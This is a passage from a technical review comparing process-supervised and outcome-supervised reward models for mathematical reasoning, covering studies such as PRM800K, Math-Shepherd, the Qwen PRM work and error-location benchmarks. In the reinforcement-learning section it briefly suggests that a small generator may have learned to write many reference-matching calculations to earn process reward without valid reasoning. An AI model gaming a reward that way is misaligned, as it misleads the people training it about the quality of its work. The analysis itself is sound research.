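This can't be the whole explanation, because Uesato and colleagues repeated the comparison on last steps alone and got a similar result. By the last step, the two labels differ only when a solution reaches the right answer through a wrong step. So the ORM must have rejected some of these solutions, even though it was trained to label them correct. The fall in trace error supports this inference. Annotators measured trace error only on solutions with the right answer, and choosing solutions by ORM instead of majority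 vote still cut it from 11.4% to 4.4%.

To predict whether $42 is right, the ORM could work out the answer internally and compare, or it could look for a step that doesn't follow. Uesato and colleagues suspect that it did the second, which is probably simpler for a model that has to give its score without writing anything down.

They warn that this result may be specific to the dataset. Judging the steps works as a shortcut if reading them is much easier than solving the problem internally, and if wrong steps seldom lead to right answers. GSM8K meets the second condition because its answers are integers that a flawed solution is unlikely to reach by luck. On a multiple-choice test with four options, a worthless argument would reach the right option about a quarter of the time, and each time the outcome label would train the verifier to accept it.

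Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026) deliberately use the same effect in *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a generative verifier with 4 billion parameters that writes out its reasoning, then a label for each step, then a label for the outcome. The reward depends only on whether the outcome label is right, but if careful step checks lead to better outcome labels, the training reinforces them too. With only 3,200 outcome-labelled solutions, Fan and colleagues report strong results on PROCESSBENCH, the test of locating first errors by Zheng and colleagues. The theory doesn't guarantee results this strong. It probably helps that the verifier has to label the steps before the outcome, and that a modern pretrained model can already check steps to some extent when prompted.

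### Competition mathematics

Lightman and colleagues worked at a much larger scale. They fine-tuned the generator, the ORM and the PRM from the base version of GPT-4. Human labellers marked the steps of the generator's solutions as positive, negative or neutral. The dataset, PRM800K, contains 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. The researchers moved 4,500 of MATH's test problems into the training set and tested on the remaining 500.

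Labelling stopped at the first error to keep the comparison with outcome labels simple. Both kinds of label show whether a solution contains a mistake, and step labels add only the position of the first one.

Lightman and colleagues mostly showed labellers "convincing wrong-answer" solutions, which the best PRM at the time rated highly but which ended on the wrong answer, rather than a random sample. A verifier learns little from a solution with an obvious mistake, whereas the PRM had to be wrong about at least one step in each of these. The team retrained the PRM several times during labelling and used the latest version to pick the next batch.

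PRM800K is a bad training set for an outcome-supervised reward model (ORM) because solutions with wrong answers are heavily over-represented in it. "Let's Verify Step by Step" instead trained its ORM on 100 random samples per problem. This training set had over ten times as many solutions as the one for the process-supervised reward model (PRM), and the two sets did not overlap. Adding the PRM800K solutions did not improve the ORM.

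With 1,860 solutions per problem to choose from, the PRM was right on 78.2% of the 500 problems, the ORM on 72.4%, and the majority vote on 69.6%. The PRM was ahead at every sample count, and its lead grew as the count rose. The ORM's small lead over majority voting is a bit disappointing for a verifier of this size trained on over a million examples.

Lightman and colleagues also tested both verifiers on recent Advanced Placement (AP) exams, which American high-school students take for college credit, and on recent AMC10 and AMC12 mathematics competitions. Each verifier chose from 100 samples per question.

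| Exam | Questions | PRM | ORM | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP Calculus | 45 | 86.7% | 68.9% | 80.0% |
| AP Chemistry | 60 | 80.0% | 68.9% | 71.7% |
| AP Physics | 45 | 86.7% | 77.8% | 82.2% |
| AMC10/12 | 84 | 53.2% | 49.1% | 32.8% |
| All | 234 | 72.9% | 63.8% | 61.3% |

The ORM did worse than majority voting on all three AP exams. Its overall lead of 2.5 points over majority voting comes entirely from the AMC, whose problems are the most like those in MATH. The PRM beat majority voting on every exam. On a 45-question exam, one question is worth more than two points, so the scores for individual exams are rough, but the pattern suggests that the PRM generalized better to unfamiliar problems. The reason may be the step labels or the harder examples in PRM800K.

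The main limitation of this result for the question of small verifiers is that the PRM that reached 78.2% was as large as the generator it judged. The 70-billion-parameter verifiers of Uesato and colleagues were also as large as their generator. Both studies vary the labels but not model size, and neither has the generator review its own solutions. Majority voting is the closest thing to self-checking in either study.

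### Replacing the human labellers with a large PRM

Lightman and colleagues point out two problems with their main comparison. The ORM and the PRM were trained on different solutions, selected in different ways. The ORM's labels also came from checking final answers, so some badly reasoned solutions were labeled correct. This is arguably a fault of the grading, not of outcome supervision itself.

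Fixing this with human labels would have cost too much, so they used the large PRM to label training data for smaller models, whose base models had used about 200 times less pretraining compute than GPT-4. They sampled between 1 and 200 solutions per problem from a small generator and labelled each set of solutions in three ways. The next table shows how the labels would differ on two flawed solutions, assuming that the large PRM judges them correctly.

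| Source of the labels | Wrong at step 3, wrong answer | Wrong at step 2, right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Final-answer check | Wrong | Correct |
| Large PRM, whole solution | Wrong | Wrong |
| Large PRM, each step | Steps 1 and 2 right, step 3 wrong | Step 1 right, step 2 wrong |

The small verifiers differed only in their training labels. Any gap between those trained on the first two sets of labels comes from how whole solutions were graded, mainly solutions that reached the right answer by luck. A gap between those trained on the last two sets comes from information about where the mistake is.

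When the verifiers chose from up to 500 solutions per problem, the one trained on step labels did significantly better than both outcome-supervised verifiers at every training set size. The verifier trained on the large PRM's whole-solution verdicts did noticeably better than the one trained on final answers. Lightman and colleagues consider those verdicts the fairer form of outcome supervision because they think MATH exaggerates the problem of right answers reached by faulty reasoning, but they leave the choice to the reader.

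This experiment is the cleanest evidence for the value of step labels, but it has limits. The labels came from a large PRM far stronger than the small verifiers trained on them, so those verifiers were partly learning to copy a better one. The large PRM had also been trained on a different generator's solutions and must have mislabeled some of the small generator's steps. Because the small verifiers judged a small generator, the experiment again leaves open whether a small verifier can judge a large generator.

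Lightman and colleagues used the same setup to measure how much the choice of solutions to label matters. They trained a small PRM on one solution per problem and had it score 1,000 more for each problem. They then built training sets in which 80% of the solutions were the highest-scoring ones with wrong answers, and 20% were the highest-scoring of the rest. This form of active learning, in which a model helps to choose the training examples, was about 2.6 times as data-efficient as random selection.

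The figure comes from comparing the slopes of two fitted lines. The largest training set fell slightly below its line, possibly because it used a fifth of the available pool. "Let's Verify Step by Step" also tested retraining the selecting model between rounds, but training became unstable for unknown reasons and the final verifiers were no better. PRM800K was collected with repeated retraining, and the effect of that retraining is unknown because testing it at full scale was too expensive.

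### Why the two studies disagree

Lightman and colleagues say their study used a more capable base model, far more human feedback and harder problems than the earlier DeepMind study by Uesato and colleagues. They attribute the different results mainly to the amount of labelling. In their small-scale experiment, a little process supervision gave similar accuracy to a lot of outcome supervision, which is close to the comparison Uesato and colleagues made. The DeepMind study had 1,560 solutions with step labels and several hundred thousand with outcome labels. PRM800K has almost fifty times as many step-labelled solutions.

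This explanation is good but incomplete. With equal numbers of labelled solutions, step labels worked better than outcome labels at every size Lightman and colleagues tried. A GSM8K study with more step labels might well have found a difference too, though probably a smaller one than on MATH. Unlike outcome labels, step labels show where a solution goes wrong and which right answers were reached by faulty reasoning. Zheng and colleagues found such answers to be rare on GSM8K and common at Olympiad level, and MATH is between the two in difficulty. The ORM on GSM8K had also learned much of the step-checking from outcome labels alone, so step labels had less to add.

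The two studies probably disagreed more because they chose solutions differently. Uesato and colleagues sampled 96 solutions and Lightman and colleagues 1,860, and the PRM's lead in the later study grew with the number of samples. With more candidates, a wrong solution that looks right is more likely to get the top score, especially if the verifier is easy to fool. In its summary of the work, *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023), OpenAI interprets the widening gap as a sign that the PRM is much more reliable. Uesato and colleagues also chose answers by a vote among the samples, weighted by score. When most samples agree on an answer, this method returns that answer with either verifier, so the verifiers look more alike than they are.

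No experiment has varied these factors one at a time across both datasets, so how much each contributed is unknown. The results do not conflict with each other or with the theorem of Jia and colleagues, which allows for a large practical difference.

### Rewarding a small generator for its steps

Process and outcome supervision can also train a generator directly, without a verifier model. Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026), in *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, compared the two on GSM8K with Qwen2.5-0.5B. They used a reinforcement learning method that samples several solutions to a problem and makes those with above-average rewards more likely. The outcome reward is 1 for a right final answer and 0 otherwise. The process reward is the share of steps whose result matches a calculation in GSM8K's reference solution, with a penalty for solutions more than 1.5 times as long as the reference. Mixed rewards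 are weighted averages of the two.

| Weight on the process reward | Weight on the outcome reward | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 63.73% |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 61.10% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 57.40% |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 49.30% |
| 0 | 1 | 53.75% |

The untrained model scored 33.13%, but Palandye and colleagues say it answered without writing out steps in that test, so some of the improvement over that score may not come from either reward.

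The ten-point lead for process rewards is large enough that the choice of 1,319 test questions is unlikely to explain it, but luck in training could explain part of it, because each result is from a single run. Palandye and colleagues acknowledge this and call the differences indicative. They also found that the model did worse with a process reward weight of 0.1 than with no process reward. They attribute this to a conflict between the two signals, but with one run per setting, it could as easily be noise.

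The quality of the reasoning is harder to judge. According to the abstract, process rewards produced more valid reasoning and solutions closer in length to the reference than outcome rewards did, but the paper's measurements on 45 problems show the opposite. Only 22% of the process-only model's solutions were logically well formed, against 40% with outcome rewards and 60% with the 0.9 mixture. Its solutions also differed most from the reference in length, by 6.49 steps on average, compared with 3.64 for outcome rewards. Surprisingly, only 64% of its steps matched the reference, while 77% did for the outcome-only model, which had no reward for matching. The 22% and 40% represent only ten and eighteen solutions, so chance may partly explain the difference. The process-only model may also have learned to write many small calculations, some of which match the reference, without learning to connect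 them.

The process reward here also differs from the labels in the earlier studies. A step earns reward only if its number matches one particular reference solution, so a valid alternative route can lose reward. The process reward also gives the model much more information than the outcome reward, including the final answer whenever the last reference calculation produces it. The study is best read as evidence that a very small generator learns GSM8K faster from worked solutions than from answers alone. It provides little evidence about which labels make a better verifier.

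Larger studies from 2026 mostly also found that step rewards help, though on other tasks. *FaithMed* (2026) trained models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters to reason from medical evidence. Step-level rewards raised accuracy by 9.2 and 8.7 points without prior fine-tuning, and by 6.1 and 5.3 points after it. Outcome rewards alone helped less, and combining them with a process score for the whole solution helped little or not at all after fine-tuning. Much of the benefit on this task therefore came from rewarding individual steps.

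In *Rewarding the Scientific Process* (2026), data-analysis agents trained with process-supervised rewards scored 78.73% on the DABench benchmark and 64.84% on TableBench, beating agents trained on outcomes alone. The outcome-only agents stopped improving after about 200 training steps, as their outputs became less varied, while the agents with process rewards kept more variety and continued to improve. Variety matters for this kind of training because a generator that always writes the same solution has no better solution to learn from.

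The best mix of process and outcome rewards seems to depend on the model. *OASES* (2026) trained search agents of two sizes on questions that require several searches, with a process reward for each stage based on how much that stage improved the outcome. The best weight on the process reward was 0.6 for the 7-billion-parameter model and 0.2 for the 14-billion-parameter model, and every positive weight beat zero. Perhaps larger models need less help from step rewards, but two sizes on one dataset are weak evidence. Many developers of reasoning models have moved to rewarding only outcomes, and their reasons concern the reliability of learned step scores as much as the information those scores carry.

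### Later comparisons of verifiers

Newer comparisons of ORMs and PRMs are less favourable to step labels than Lightman and colleagues' was. *Entropy-Regularized Process Reward Model* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) trained an ORM and several PRMs from the same 8-billion-parameter model, using about 260,000 solutions from each of two generators of similar size. The step labels, 1.5 million per generator, came from rollouts, with no human labelling. With one generator, Mistral-MetaMath-7b, the PRMs mostly kept improving as the number of samples rose and the ORM did not, much as on PRM800K. With the other, deepseek-math-7b-instruct, the ORM was very strong on GSM8K, and on MATH the verifiers gained little between 4 and 64 samples. How the two kinds of verifier ranked therefore depended on which generator produced the solutions, even with the same training recipe.

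Combining process and outcome labels may be better than choosing between them. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) measured best-of-N accuracy on the 500 MATH problems, averaged over six generators and between 8 and 128 samples. Adding outcome supervision to an existing process-trained verifier raised the average from 72.1% to 73.4%, and the paper's own method of combining them reached 74.4%. That was slightly ahead of Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, which had trained on a large additional set of step labels. A cruder combination, which used outcome labels to generate artificial step labels, did substantially worse. Uesato and colleagues had combined the two kinds of supervision out of necessity when they initialized their PRM from the ORM.

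All of these verifiers judged mathematics. In its 2023 summary, OpenAI said it was unknown whether the advantage of process supervision would carry over to other domains. *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling* (2025), the broadest attempt to find out, compares four kinds of verifier across 14 domains: ORMs and PRMs that output only a score, and ORMs and PRMs that write out their reasoning first. Among the score-only verifiers, the ORM did about as well as the PRM. Among those that write out their reasoning, the PRM was not competitive, while the ORM was the most reliable of all four and improved results in every domain. The 5.8-point lead that step labels gave on competition mathematics is therefore not a general rule. It came from careful human labels in a subject where people can usually agree on whether a step is correct. A verifier trained on cheaper labels, or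 in a field where steps are harder to judge, may not have that lead.

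## Where step labels come from and how they limit a verifier

OpenAI paid people to label the 800,000 steps of PRM800K, which few other developers can afford to do. Cheaper methods take step labels from other models, from final answers, or from both. Each source introduces different errors, and a verifier trained on the labels tends to learn them.

### Labels from rollouts

In *Math-Shepherd*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) replaced human annotators with a language model called the completer. From each step, the completer generates several continuations of the solution, called rollouts, and a program checks each final answer against the known one. The soft label is the share of rollouts that reach the right answer, so a step with three successes in eight gets 0.375. The hard label is "correct" if any rollout succeeds and "wrong" if all fail, so the same step is labeled "correct".

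Both labels measure whether the completer can still reach the answer, not whether the step is correct. Suppose one rollout in ten from Tim's mistaken step 3 still reaches $34, because the completer goes back to the problem and accounts for the word "each". The chance that at least one of eight rollouts succeeds is then 1 − 0.9⁸, or 57%, so the wrong step gets the label "correct" more often than not. Hard problems produce the opposite error. If the completer succeeds from a correct step only 20% of the time, all eight rollouts fail with probability 0.8⁸, or 17%, and the step is then labeled "wrong".

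| Completer's success rate from the step | Chance of the label "wrong", 8 rollouts | Chance of the label "wrong", 32 rollouts |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 66% | 19% |
| 10% | 43% | 3% |
| 20% | 17% | 0.1% |
| 50% | 0.4% | practically 0% |

These figures are the same for correct and incorrect steps, so running more rollouts mislabels fewer correct steps but more incorrect ones. With 32 rollouts, a correct step with a 20% success rate is almost never labeled "wrong", but a wrong step with a 5% recovery rate is labeled "correct" 81% of the time, up from 34% with eight rollouts. Using a stronger completer has a similar trade-off, because it finishes more solutions from correct steps but also repairs more wrong ones.

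The labels were still good enough to help. Wang and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter completer, with eight rollouts per step, to label about 440,000 solutions to GSM8K and MATH problems. They trained a 70-billion-parameter verifier for GSM8K and a 34-billion-parameter one for MATH. These process reward models (PRMs) beat outcome reward models (ORMs) by 0.7 to 1.4 points on GSM8K and 1.7 to 4.1 points on 500 MATH problems when choosing among 256 samples from three large generators. Because the verifiers were about five to ten times the size of the completer, the study shows that a small model can label data for a large verifier, but it doesn't show that a small verifier is enough.

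### Rollouts, judges and people compared

In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, the Qwen team at Alibaba compared label sources by training several verifiers from the same 7-billion-parameter mathematics model. Two used the same 860,000 solutions, but one had step labels from rollouts and the other had step labels from a prompted judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct. The team also trained verifiers on the public Math-Shepherd data and on PRM800K.

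| Source of the step labels | Labelled solutions | Best-of-8 accuracy | First-error F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts (Math-Shepherd) | 440,000 | 64.3% | 28.9 |
| Rollouts (Qwen) | 860,000 | 65.9% | 40.1 |
| Prompted judge | 860,000 | 65.3% | 46.5 |
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 64.9% | 56.5 |

Best-of-8 accuracy is the average over seven tests, and first-error F1 is the average over the four parts of PROCESSBENCH. The verifier trained on human labels was the best at detecting errors and used the least training data. Its labels covered only MATH problems, but it also did best on the two Olympiad-level parts.

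The comparison between Qwen's rollout labels and the judge's labels is the cleanest, because only the labels differ. The verifier trained on rollout labels had a higher F1 on GSM8K (74.0 against 60.9) but a much lower one on Omni-MATH (19.8 against 36.1). This is roughly as expected, since completers often fail from correct steps on hard problems. The rollout-trained verifier passed only 54% of the flawless Omni-MATH solutions, while the one trained on judge labels passed 95%. But rollout labels do not always make a verifier too strict. The verifier trained on the Math-Shepherd labels, which also come from rollouts, passed 95% of the flawless solutions and found only 4% of the errors.

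### How best-of-N hides poor step judgement

These differences barely show up in best-of-8 accuracy. The verifier trained on human labels scored 16 points higher in F1 than the one trained on Qwen's rollout labels, but one point lower in best-of-8 accuracy. All four verifiers scored below majority voting, which reached 66.2%, and their scores are too close together to rank them with confidence.

This is partly because best-of-N counts a solution as a success if its final answer is right, even if the reasoning is wrong. A verifier gets no credit for rejecting such a solution, and may lose a point if it chooses a wrong answer instead. The Qwen team measured how often verifiers find the first error in these solutions. On the 259 examples from Omni-MATH, the verifier trained on Math-Shepherd labels found it 1.2% of the time, and the one trained on PRM800K found it 28.2% of the time.

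Some PRMs also seem to score mostly the final answer. For four of the public verifiers that the team examined, the lowest step score fell on the last step in more than 40% of the solutions. The last step usually contains the answer, and the lowest score strongly affects the ranking under both the product and minimum rules. These verifiers behave much like ORMs, even though they score every step. Developers who tune a PRM for best-of-N accuracy may strengthen this tendency without noticing.

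### Filtering by agreement

Rollout labels and judge labels contain different mistakes, so the Qwen team kept only the solutions where both labels marked the same step as the first error. About 40% of the 860,000 solutions remained. A verifier trained on them located errors about as well as one trained on all the judge's labels, and much better than one trained on all the rollout labels.

An invented example shows why discarding so much data can help. Suppose each source misplaces the first error in 30% of solutions, independently of the other, and when both are wrong they choose the same wrong place one time in five. They then agree on the right place in 49% of solutions and on a wrong place in 1.8%. The filter keeps about half of the data, and the error rate among the labels falls from 30% to 3.5%. Real mistakes are probably less independent, because the completer and the judge are likely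 to fail on the same problems.

In a larger experiment with 3 million examples, hard and soft rollout labels gave similar results before filtering, but hard labels were clearly better on the 1.5 million examples that remained. A soft label might give a correct step on a hard problem only 0.4, which trains the verifier to score such steps too low. The Qwen team suspect that noise hid this problem before filtering. They also tried stricter hard labels, and results got worse as they required more successful rollouts.

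The team's released 7-billion-parameter verifier, trained with agreement filtering, reached an F1 of 73.5. Its best-of-8 accuracy was 67.6%, slightly above majority voting. It found the first error in 56% of the 259 Omni-MATH solutions that had right answers but wrong steps.

### Progress measured with another model

Rollouts can also measure how much a step helps. *Rewarding Progress* (Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) labels each step with its progress, the change in success rate from before the step to after it. This is the advantage function that Jia and colleagues analysed, but Setlur and colleagues measure it with a policy they call the prover, which differs from the generator's policy.

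The generator is a poor choice of prover. If it nearly always fails, its success rate is close to zero both before and after most steps, so almost every step appears to make no progress. In reinforcement learning, adding the generator's own progress as a reward gives the same update as rewarding outcomes alone, because the standard method already computes that progress. A very strong prover is also a poor choice, because it can succeed even after a useless step.

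One way to make a suitable prover is to give the generator *K* attempts and keep a correct one if there is one. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, this prover succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*. For example, the generator might succeed 10% of the time after a good step and 2% after a bad one.

| Attempts (*K*) | Success after the good step | Success after the bad step | Difference |
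|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 2% | 8 points |
| 8 | 57% | 15% | 42 points |
| 500 | nearly 100% | nearly 100% | almost none |

Setlur and colleagues found that provers improved the generator most when *K* was above 1 but not too large. In their theory, a good prover distinguishes clearly between the generator's steps, and its progress correlates with the generator's. Some provers weaker than the generator meet both conditions, so a weak model can supply labels that improve a stronger one.

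Verifiers trained to predict progress guided a beam search with Gemma 2 generators of 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. Beam search extends several partial solutions at once and keeps the highest-scoring ones. Each score combined the generator's chance of success with a weighted measure of the prover's progress. At an equal computing budget, this was over 8% more accurate than using an outcome reward model (ORM) to rank finished solutions. Both the verifier and the search method differed, so the labels may not account for all of the gain.

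Progress is also different from correctness. Setlur and colleagues argue that a generator may need trivial, repetitive or even incorrect steps to find the answer, and a progress label can reward these steps. A verifier trained on progress labels may therefore guide a search well without being good at finding the first wrong step.

### Step scores from outcome labels

*Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2024) derives step scores from outcome labels without any rollouts. The method starts with two copies of a language model and trains only one of them. The other stays fixed as a reference. The score of a solution *y* is

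*r*(*y*) = β log(π(*y*) / π_ref(*y*)),

where π(*y*) and π_ref(*y*) are the probabilities that the trained and reference copies assign to the text, and β is a constant. Training raises this score for solutions with right answers and lowers it for the rest. The probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its successive steps, so the logarithm turns the score into a sum with one term per step. Each term serves as the score for its step. With β = 1, if the trained copy gives Tim's step 3 a probability of 0.02 and the reference gives it 0.10, the step scores log 0.2, or about −1.6.

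The running total after a step also has a useful interpretation. It equals

β log E[exp(*r*(*y*)/β)],

where the average is over all the ways in which the reference model could finish the solution. In effect, the running total summarises the scores of rollouts that nobody has to sample, and each step's score is the change in that summary. This makes it similar to a progress label. But the formula holds for any pair of language models, however badly trained, so it does not guarantee that the step scores are accurate.

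In practice, verifiers trained on outcome labels have been poor at finding errors. Fan and colleagues reimplemented the method with a Qwen3 model of 4 billion parameters. Its F1 score for finding the first error was 26.7 after training on 3,200 outcome-labelled solutions and 41.5 after training on 197,000. The same model scored 63.8 when prompted to act as a judge, without further training. In a best-of-8 test, the version trained on 197,000 solutions reached 68.8%, one point above majority voting, so its weak step judgement was again not visible in the best-of-N result.

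### Step judgement from outcome-only reinforcement learning

Fan and colleagues' own verifier, which writes out its reasoning before it labels anything, learned far more from outcome labels. Reinforcement learning with the same 4-billion-parameter model and 3,200 solutions raised F1 from 63.8 to 77.7. F1 rose from 60.3 to 85.2 with a version of the model that already wrote long chains of thought.

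Most of the improvement depends on the written reasoning. When Fan and colleagues had the first model output only labels, F1 improved by 0.7 points instead of 13.9. Better problem-solving does not explain the improvement. When the same model was trained by reinforcement learning to solve problems rather than check solutions, it scored 62.8, slightly lower than before training.

Two theorems in the paper help to explain why rewarding outcomes can teach step-checking. Together they give a lower bound on how much information the written reasoning contains about which steps are correct:

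information about the steps ≥ *H*(*D* | *R*) − *H*_b(*P*_e) − *H*(*D* | *Y*, *R*).

Here *D* is whether the solution is right, *R* is the verifier's internal representation before it writes anything, *Y* is the true step labels, and *P*_e is the verifier's error rate on outcomes. *H* measures uncertainty in bits, and *H*_b(*P*_e) is the uncertainty of an event with probability *P*_e. Suppose that before the verifier starts writing, both outcomes are equally likely (1 bit of uncertainty), and that knowing the step labels would reduce this to 0.2 bits. With a 10% error rate, the reasoning must contain at least 1 − 0.47 − 0.2 = 0.33 bits about the steps. With a 30% error rate, the bound is negative and so guarantees nothing.

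The bound therefore weakens if the verifier can guess the outcome without reasoning, if training fails to make its outcome verdicts accurate, or if correct steps do not determine whether the solution succeeds. Fan and colleagues separately require that the starting model be able to write faithful step-by-step checks. The method may still work if any of these requirements is not met, since a verifier can learn more than the bound guarantees.

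Even under ideal conditions, the theorems guarantee very little about locating errors. The outcome is either yes or no, so the bound cannot exceed one bit, whereas finding the first error in a ten-step solution takes about 3.5 bits if the ten possible locations and the absence of any error are all equally likely. Much of the success on PROCESSBENCH probably comes from checking skills that the model already had and that training made more reliable.

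The method also helped less on tasks where an agent uses tools over several turns, raising accuracy at finding the first bad step by only 2.5 to 5.4 points on average. Agents often fail because they omit an action or gather too little evidence, so the outcome is less informative about any particular step. In another test on mathematics, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct quickly improved at judging outcomes, but its F1 peaked early and then fell. A version of the model distilled from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 improved on both measures. Fan and colleagues suggest stopping training when outcome accuracy levels off and the verifier's responses start getting shorter.

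### A cheaper substitute for rollouts

Running rollouts from every step takes a lot of compute. With 10,000 problems, ten solutions each and eight steps per solution, the rollouts have to start from 800,000 different places. *SAPO* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reduces this number by using the verifier to estimate where the first error is. The verifier scores every step, and *SAPO* picks the step whose score drops most from the previous step's. The generator then runs rollouts only from that step and the one before it.

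| From the step before | From the suspect | Change to the labels |
|---|---|---|
| A rollout succeeds | All rollouts fail | None, because the guess was right |
| A rollout succeeds | A rollout succeeds | The suspect becomes "correct" |
| All rollouts fail | All rollouts fail | The step before becomes "wrong" |

The verifier trains on the corrected labels and the rollouts, then picks good and bad solutions for training the generator, and the cycle repeats. Chen and colleagues tested this with models of 0.5 to 2 billion parameters, using the same base model for the generator and the verifier. Labelling took a third to half of the computation and time needed to run rollouts from every step.

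The procedure saves work but can leave some labels wrong, because each correction moves the supposed error by only one step. If the verifier places the error at step 6 but it is actually at step 3, the procedure relabels step 5 and leaves steps 3 and 4 marked "correct". Even in the third round, the verifier's initial labels failed the check for 51% to 55% of GSM8K solutions and 63% to 76% of solutions to programming problems.

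The method still gave useful training signals. After three rounds, it beat outcome-only reinforcement learning on GSM8K with Llama-3.2-1B (34.2% to 26.5%) and Gemma-2-2B (49.7% to 44.7%), but did worse with Qwen-2.5-0.5B (41.6% to 46.2%). The verifiers became better at judging steps over the rounds, even as their best-of-N accuracy fell. However, Chen and colleagues removed solutions with right answers but wrong steps from their test of step judgement. Rollout labels are especially likely to be wrong for these solutions, so the test probably overstates how well verifiers trained on such labels judge steps.

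### When a verifier can surpass its labeller

A verifier can average out random errors in its labels, but it learns systematic ones. With eight rollouts, a correct step with a 20% success rate gets the hard label "correct" 83% of the time. A verifier that sees many similar steps should learn a score of about 0.83 and accept these steps, even though some of their labels were wrong. But it should also learn to accept wrong steps with a 10% recovery rate, because 57% of their labels are "correct", and more data will not fix this. Chen and colleagues therefore treat the generator's own step-by-step rollouts as the upper limit for a verifier trained on them.

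That limit applies to the labels, and the completer's own judgments may be less accurate than the labels, because rollout labels depend on known final answers that the completer would not have when checking a solution. A small verifier trained on rollout labels could therefore judge solutions better than the completer.

Labels from a judge without access to the answers leave less room for this. In the Qwen team's experiments, the 72-billion-parameter judge scored 61.2 on PROCESSBENCH, while the 7-billion-parameter verifier trained only on its labels scored 46.5. The released verifier of the same size scored 73.5, higher than the judge. This is most likely because agreement filtering used the known answers to remove many of the judge's mistakes, although the two verifiers' training sets also differed in other ways.

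Human labels can also make a small verifier better than any available model's labels could. Outcome-only reinforcement learning doesn't train the verifier to copy a labelling model, and Fan and colleagues' verifiers clearly surpassed the models they started from, but it needs outcomes that someone can check. Proofs, essays and open-ended research may have no answer key, so a developer who cannot pay for human labels has to rely on a judge model. A small verifier trained that way is likely to be a cheaper and somewhat worse version of the judge.

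## Tests of finding errors in written solutions

The most direct way to compare a small verifier with a large judge is to give both the same written solutions and ask each to find the first wrong step, if there is one. Annotators have already marked that step or marked the solution as correct throughout. The test involves no sampling or voting. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) distinguishes the ability to tell right final answers from wrong ones from the ability to find faulty steps, and argues that evaluations should report both.

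This design is less useful for studying self-checking, because the solutions usually come from a fixed set of models and most checkers judge work they did not write. A model that finds other models' errors may still miss its own. A test can show this only if it records each solution's author and reports scores separately for each author.

### Finding mistakes and fixing them

Self-correction requires finding a mistake and repairing it. Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) tested these skills separately in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*. Their dataset contains 2,186 solutions that Google's PaLM 2 Unicorn wrote for five tasks: sorting words, tracking shuffled objects, logical deduction, multi-step arithmetic and closing brackets in the right order. Human annotators marked the first logical error for four of the tasks, and a program did most of the marking for the bracket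 task. The tasks need no expertise, and the annotators agreed almost perfectly.

In one solution, Unicorn has to sort "hypochlorite", "ponderosa", "phone" and "credulity". Its fourth step drops "hypochlorite" from the list, yet the final answer has all four words in the right order. A checker is marked correct on this solution only if it identifies the fourth step as the error.

Large models of the time were bad at finding errors. GPT-4 was the best of five, with an overall accuracy of 52.9% when it answered yes or no about each step. Unicorn scored 24.7% with its best prompt and GPT-3.5-Turbo 14.8%. A reported mistake was also an unreliable sign that the answer was wrong. Because 85% of the sample had wrong answers, calling every solution wrong would have scored 78 on the study's weighted F1. Two thirds of the combinations of model, prompt and task scored lower than that.

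More elaborate checking did not reliably help. On shuffled objects, GPT-4 scored 90.7% when it wrote out its reasoning about every step and 65.3% when it only answered yes or no. On logical deduction, writing out the reasoning lowered its score from 67.7% to 10.3%. Models that judged steps one at a time also passed fewer of the flawless solutions. Tyen and colleagues suspect that each extra judgement adds another chance of a false alarm. For example, a checker that wrongly flags 5% of correct steps would pass a flawless ten-step solution only about 60% of the time.

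Unicorn was much better at repairing errors. Given the location of the first wrong step, it kept the earlier steps, sampled up to eight replacements until one differed from the original, and completed the solution from there. This corrected 18% to 44% of the wrong answers, depending on the task. Restarting from a randomly chosen step corrected only 5% to 22%.

Even when the location of the error was known exactly, repairs made between 7% and 11% of the right answers wrong on four of the five tasks. These solutions contained a wrong step that had not affected the answer, and the repair replaced it with something worse. On the shuffled objects task, repairs fixed 44% of the wrong answers and made 7% of the right ones wrong. At those rates, a generator that starts at 50% accuracy would rise to 68.6%, but one that starts at 99% would fall to 92.8%. The second figure is probably too low, because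 it is based on only three right answers made wrong out of 45, and a generator that is right 99% of the time would presumably write fewer wrong steps in its correct solutions.

### A small classifier trained on other tasks

Tyen and colleagues then tested whether a small trained model could locate the mistakes. They fine-tuned PaLM 2 Otter, a much smaller model in the same family as Unicorn, on four of the tasks and tested it on the fifth. The table gives its accuracy at locating mistakes on each held-out task.

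| Task | Small trained classifier | Unicorn, one question per solution | Unicorn, best prompt | GPT-4, best prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word sorting | 22.3% | 11.7% | 16.3% | 44.3% |
| Shuffled objects | 37.7% | 18.0% | 55.7% | 90.7% |
| Logical deduction | 6.0% | 6.7% | 38.0% | 67.7% |
| Multi-step arithmetic | 26.0% | 22.0% | 23.7% | 44.0% |
| Brackets | 33.6% | 11.0% | 17.9% | 44.3% |

The study compares the classifier with Unicorn's answers to a single question about the whole solution, and the classifier did better on four of the five tasks. It did better on only three against Unicorn's best prompt, and on none against GPT-4's best prompt. It was also not accurate enough to be useful for repairs. In simulations with classifiers of varying accuracy, repairs fixed more solutions than they spoiled on most tasks only when the classifier's accuracy reached about 60% to 70%.

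The result is modest, but it is early evidence that training can make up for a model's smaller size, even when the training covers other tasks. The test also includes a case of self-checking, because Unicorn wrote all the solutions it judged. GPT-4 located Unicorn's mistakes far better than Unicorn did, but GPT-4 was also the stronger model, so the difference may have nothing to do with who wrote the solutions. Tyen and colleagues expect Unicorn's scores to be biased, since they chose the sample by whether Unicorn's answers were right.

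### PROCESSBENCH and the verifiers of 2024

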